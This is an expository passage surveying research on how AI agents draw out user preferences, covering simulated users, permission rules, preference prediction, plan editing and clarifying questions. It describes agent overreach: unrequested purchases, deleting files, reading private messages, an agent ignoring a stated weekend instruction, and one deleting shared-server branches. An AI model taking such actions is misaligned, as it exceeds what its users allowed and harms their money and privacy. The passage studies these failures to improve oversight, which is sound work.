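### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users can pass for real ones in writing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments, which is not reliably different from guessing. But the judges saw only the transcripts, and two users can write the same way while wanting different things, as Ruth and Owen do.

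*Lost in Simulation* (2026), whose subtitle describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies" for human ones, reports clearer differences in behaviour. Conversations with simulated and human users were about equally long, but simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite expressions about twice as often. Instructing the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences, so better instructions may make them more realistic.

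It is hard to instruct a simulated user to act like a person who doesn't know the answer. If a simulated Ruth has "home by six" in her instructions, she will give the right reply every time an agent asks when she needs to be back. The real Ruth, typing between two meetings, might reply "any time after the meeting" and remember an hour later that she has to pick up her son. If she remembers the pick-up only half the time when asked, the question helps her half as much as the test indicates but interrupts her just as much.

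These tests probably make asking look more effective than it would be with real requesters. Researchers create the hidden preference by removing details from a text that somebody has already written, so it is always definite, easy to put into words, and the same from the first question to the last. Such a test could not include a family pricing aquarium passes that hasn't decided whether to go at weekends. Simulated users also reply at once and never get tired of questions unless researchers program them to behave otherwise.

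The burden that an agent's questions place on a user is especially hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a survey for people who had worked with an agent on customer service tasks. It covers whether the agent asked too few or too many clarifying questions and how much effort it took to answer them. A model could fill in the same survey, but its answers about effort would not reflect any effort a person had made.

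These tests may underestimate how useful an agent's questions are when the simulated user answers only what the agent asks. A question that misses the point can still remind a real person of what they left unsaid. If the agent asked the real Ruth which London airport she preferred to fly home from, she might reply that she didn't mind, as long as she was back in time to collect Sam.

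## Experiments on drawing out preferences before the agent acts

Real people can decline to state a preference in advance, which simulated users seldom do. When asked whether an agent may spend money, for example, a person can answer "check with me when it comes up". Researchers have tried to draw out preferences by having people write rules, predicting their answers from earlier ones, involving them in planning and asking them questions. Most tests of these methods with real people are small, and few measure whether the result suited the person who asked for it.

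### Four rules for a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared rules with two other ways of giving permission. Each of the 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

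One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44 people, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

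| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most necessary actions went ahead and people felt about equally in control.

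The rules did little because most left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "automatically" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). People who had to approve every action allowed only 40.3% of the same seven overreach actions.

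Those two approval rates aren't quite comparable, because anyone who had written "never" didn't see the prompt and so couldn't refuse it. But even if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach in the rules group went ahead. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since this group saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. The experiment can't show why it happened, but participants may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that any action that reached them had passed a check.

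Choosing "ask" was reasonable because each rule had to cover so much. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples from each category, and in 66 of 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers. They chose "ask" rules for 53 of those 66.

The breadth of the categories is only part of the explanation, though. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked all 70 attempts without stopping anything necessary. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, and the group blocked 34 of the 70 attempts. They couldn't have known beforehand that no useful request would come up.

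Software would also have to work out which rule applies to an action. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort agents' tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. With the model's categories, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Participants in the main study didn't encounter these errors, because the actions in that study had fixed categories.

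Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. These later recruits might have differed from the others and skewed the comparison, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. That left 94 people, 16 of whom had written rules. The rules group now blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). Including the later recruits had narrowed this gap, so they can't have caused it.

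This check doesn't explain why the first sample was so uneven. Equal odds would have put about 31 of the 94 people in each group, and chance alone would rarely leave one with only 16. The software may have used unequal odds, which would not bias the results. But if more people gave up when they had to write rules, those who continued may have been unusually willing to say yes, and both analyses include them.

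### Overreach that people approve of

One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but 88% of the people who had to approve each action allowed it.

| Overreach action | Allowed by people who approved everything | Allowed by rules group when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
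| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Most participants evidently didn't mind the call, and some probably found it helpful. An action can therefore exceed the task without going against the requester's wishes. Ruth's 19:10 flight is the opposite case, since it fits her request but leaves her son waiting.

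On the six actions other than the airport call, the rules group still blocked only about 45% of the overreach, compared with 68% for people asked to approve every action. But Yan measured how well each design kept the agent to its task, not how well it served the participants, and some of the people who allowed the insurance may have wanted it.

Participants' answers to questions before the simulated day give some idea of their wishes. Outcomes in the rules group matched those answers 3.3 points less often than outcomes in the group with a model reviewer, a difference that could be due to chance. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never do something, wrote an "ask" rule for that category and then faced such an action, and in 24 of them the participant approved it.

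Those approvals may have been careless, but the wording had also changed. The earlier question described an assistant buying "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". The prompt offered to add $12 travel insurance to the trip and didn't mention that the participant hadn't requested it. A person could sincerely object to the first and be happy with the second once they knew it cost $12.

None of the four rules would have helped Ruth much. "Ask before spending" would show her the same payment prompt she is liable to approve, and "never spend" would leave her without a ticket. The instruction she needs, "home by six on school days", describes the result she wants. Yan's experiment tested rules about what an agent may do, so it doesn't show whether people would write useful rules about results.

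### How an old yes becomes a false preference

Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts people's decisions about sharing data, so people don't have to write rules. It improved once it had a person's answers from one to four earlier tasks, mostly because it wrongly refused fewer requests. Without those answers, it refused 34.3% of the requests people would have allowed, and with them it refused 20.9%. It also granted fewer of the requests people would have refused, but that rate fell only from 30.6% to 25.4%.

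Accuracy also depended on how much people differed. With a full history, the system correctly predicted every decision about sharing hobbies and interests, on which people largely agreed, but only 59.1% of decisions about payment details, on which they disagreed sharply. Prediction was therefore least accurate where it depended most on knowing the particular person.

Even when software correctly records a yes, it can be wrong about what the person wants. Wu and colleagues let participants answer "yes, always share" or "yes, but ask me next time", and offered the same choice between permanent and temporary for refusals. For travel-booking tools, participants chose the permanent yes 32.6% of the time and the temporary one 45.4% of the time. A plain "Allow" button doesn't record this difference, so a product that treats each click as a lasting preference will give the agent permissions that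 many people meant to withhold.

Participants also agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a task required it. They presumably meant to share what the task needed. A system that learned from those answers could conclude that they were happy to share the data even when the task didn't require it, and would then repeat the mistake without giving them another chance to notice it.

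Prediction is safer if the software records the circumstances along with the answer. "She let the airline have her passport number for an international booking" supports a narrower prediction than "she shares her passport number".

### Planning with the agent

Editing a draft plan may be easier for a requester than writing rules for cases she hasn't met, because the draft gives her something concrete to respond to. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that introduced the Microsoft agent, reports how 12 people used it for tasks such as pricing aquarium passes. These appear to be the same sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their first study, so they don't count as separate evidence.

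Seven of the 12 participants edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a subjective preference. Ten changed something while it was working. People valued being able to make changes midway because neither they nor the agent could foresee every decision. But the agent didn't always comply. It looked up Monday prices for one participant who had told it to use a weekend day. A requester who has stated a preference may also check less carefully because she thinks the matter is settled.

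Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was underspecified. One, who was looking for restaurant recommendations, wanted it to ask about their budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once. But three found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the new plan. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether editing gave people results that suited them better.

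*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts a shared plan inside a researcher's project document. The researcher can edit the steps, take over some of them, run one at a time, and change the rest of the plan after seeing the output. The study compared this system with an ordinary chat version of the agent by having sixteen researchers use both on research tasks.

Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than chat, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5. Ratings of ease of use didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session reading output and 15% working on it or on steps of their own, compared with 54% reading and 3% editing with chat. The median rating for the usefulness of the output was still 3.5 for both. Feng and colleagues point out that usefulness also depends on things outside the system's control, such as how much a researcher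 had already thought about the problem.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the laboratory, most had left every step to the agent, partly because time was short or they were curious about what it could do. On their own projects they kept more steps for themselves, including writing arguments and choosing a direction. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea. People who keep a step don't need to explain the preference behind it, since they make the decision themselves.

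*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026; not the same He as in *Plan-Then-Execute*) tested whether better editing tools make planning less of a burden. The 13 participants, all from an industrial research laboratory, received flawed plans for answering factual questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. In one session, they could edit steps by hand or have a model rewrite the whole plan. In the other, they could also have the model rewrite a selected part, and could merge or split steps automatically.

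| | Basic tools | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan quality, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Average time per task | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of editing steps, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier, but the results were slightly worse: 33 of 52 answers were correct with them and 37 of 52 without. This difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that participants put the saved effort into better plans. They checked intermediate results carefully at the start of a session and later accepted output that looked plausible, which He, Kim and colleagues attribute to fatigue. The researchers conclude that richer tools shift the work from writing changes to checking them.

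People also found that typing an instruction took less effort than editing steps by hand, but felt the resulting changes matched their intentions less closely. With the basic tools, they rated the match at 5.6 out of 7 for typed instructions and 6.4 for manual edits. Participants considered it a gamble to have the model rewrite a whole plan. If Ruth typed "get me home by six", she would have to check that the new plan still got her to the meeting on time.

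These tasks had correct answers, so the study measured how well people repaired plans and didn't involve unstated preferences. One question came close because it asked for the average tuition at the "top 5" universities on the West Coast, which depends on what a person counts as top. The graders accepted any figure that looked reasonable, which shows how hard such a question is to score without knowing who is asking.

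### Questions and examples

Editing a plan still depends on the requester noticing what is missing. In generative elicitation, a language model takes on more of that work by asking open or yes-or-no questions, or by inventing borderline cases for the person to judge. It then uses the answers to predict what the person would want in new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and tested it with people on tasks such as recommending articles. They found that the answers were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves. People also reported that the process took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

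Invented cases might help Ruth more than a general question would. She could easily say no to "Do you have any preferences about the return flight?", but to answer "Would a flight that lands at half past eight be all right?" she has to picture the evening. However, the agent has to choose to ask about arrival time, when it could just as well have asked about luggage or airports.

Pranav M R and colleagues showed that a model can learn to ask real people better questions. Two further studies from 2026 look at whether people want to be asked.

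*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) showed people in the United States a message to a chatbot with three possible replies: a direct answer, a practical question, such as one to clarify the task, and a question meant to explore the topic. People most often preferred the direct answer and thought it more natural. They were most open to questions when the message sought advice about a dilemma or concerned creative work or research.

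This seems to conflict with the five Magentic-UI users who wanted more questions, but the survey participants were rating single replies to messages, with no task that could go wrong. A direct answer that misses the point takes a few seconds to read and correct, whereas an agent that makes a wrong assumption may spend ten minutes on the wrong task or buy the wrong ticket. So people may reasonably want few questions from a chatbot and more from an agent that is about to spend their money.

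People also differ in how they like to state their preferences. In the first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), responses to different ways of drawing out preferences varied more between people than between tasks, and participants began to form views on how they wanted the system to do it. Three of them later used the system for their own work over three days, after which the researchers showed them a profile of how they seemed to like being asked. Three people are too few to establish whether such a profile helps. But if the differences between people hold up, a fixed number of questions for each kind of task would irritate some users and leave others wanting more.

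### Preferences that form on seeing the options

All these methods assume that the requester has a preference to draw out. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answer depends on how they are asked. In their best-known experiments, from the early 1970s, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, which makes it hard to say which they preferred.

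If the same is true of agents' tasks, an agent that asks early may get an answer the requester would not stand by later. A person without a ready answer might make one up to be helpful. Tests with simulated users who answer from a fixed profile, such as the one in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), can't detect this problem.

Cocoa's users provide some evidence that preferences change in this way. One researcher wanted studies of practical applications, and the agent produced search terms the researcher hadn't expected but mostly kept, judging them useful for broadening the search. More generally, Feng and colleagues found that people revised their plans as earlier results clarified what they wanted to explore. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the people who added dishes to an order after seeing the menu may have been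 doing the same.

In such cases it is hard to tell whether a person formed a preference or remembered one, and the difference affects what an agent should do. Someone has to collect Ruth's son by six, whatever flights the agent shows her. An early question can remind her of that, and her answer will still be true when she sees the fares. But she may not have decided whether to pay £90 more for the early flight or ask a neighbour to collect him. She can decide that more easily when she sees the two flights than when the agent asks, "How much is it worth to you to be home by six?"

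For preferences of this second sort, concrete choices and drafts have an advantage over questions asked in advance. The agent could show Ruth a return that lands before five beside one that lands at half past eight, with both prices. It can do this without knowing about the after-school club, but it needs to pick options that differ in a way that might matter. Two of the seven possible return flights get her home in time. Showing her the earliest and the latest would always include one of those two, while showing her two flights at random would do so for only 11 of the 21 possible pairs.

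If people construct preferences from what they see, whoever selects the options also influences the answer. A very expensive early flight, for example, could make the 19:10 look like a bargain. Asking about commitments before showing any flights would partly prevent this, because Ruth would have mentioned the pick-up before a low fare could distract her. The agent would then have interrupted her twice, which is excessive for a bus ticket but may be worthwhile for a flight she can't cancel.

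An agent can offer a draft only when it can show a result without committing to it. The agent that deleted branches from a shared server could have listed them first, and the developer might have recognised a colleague's work. But the list would still end in an "Approve" button, which the developer could click without reading. Ruth would have to pick between two flights rather than click "Approve", although she could still pick the cheaper one out of habit.
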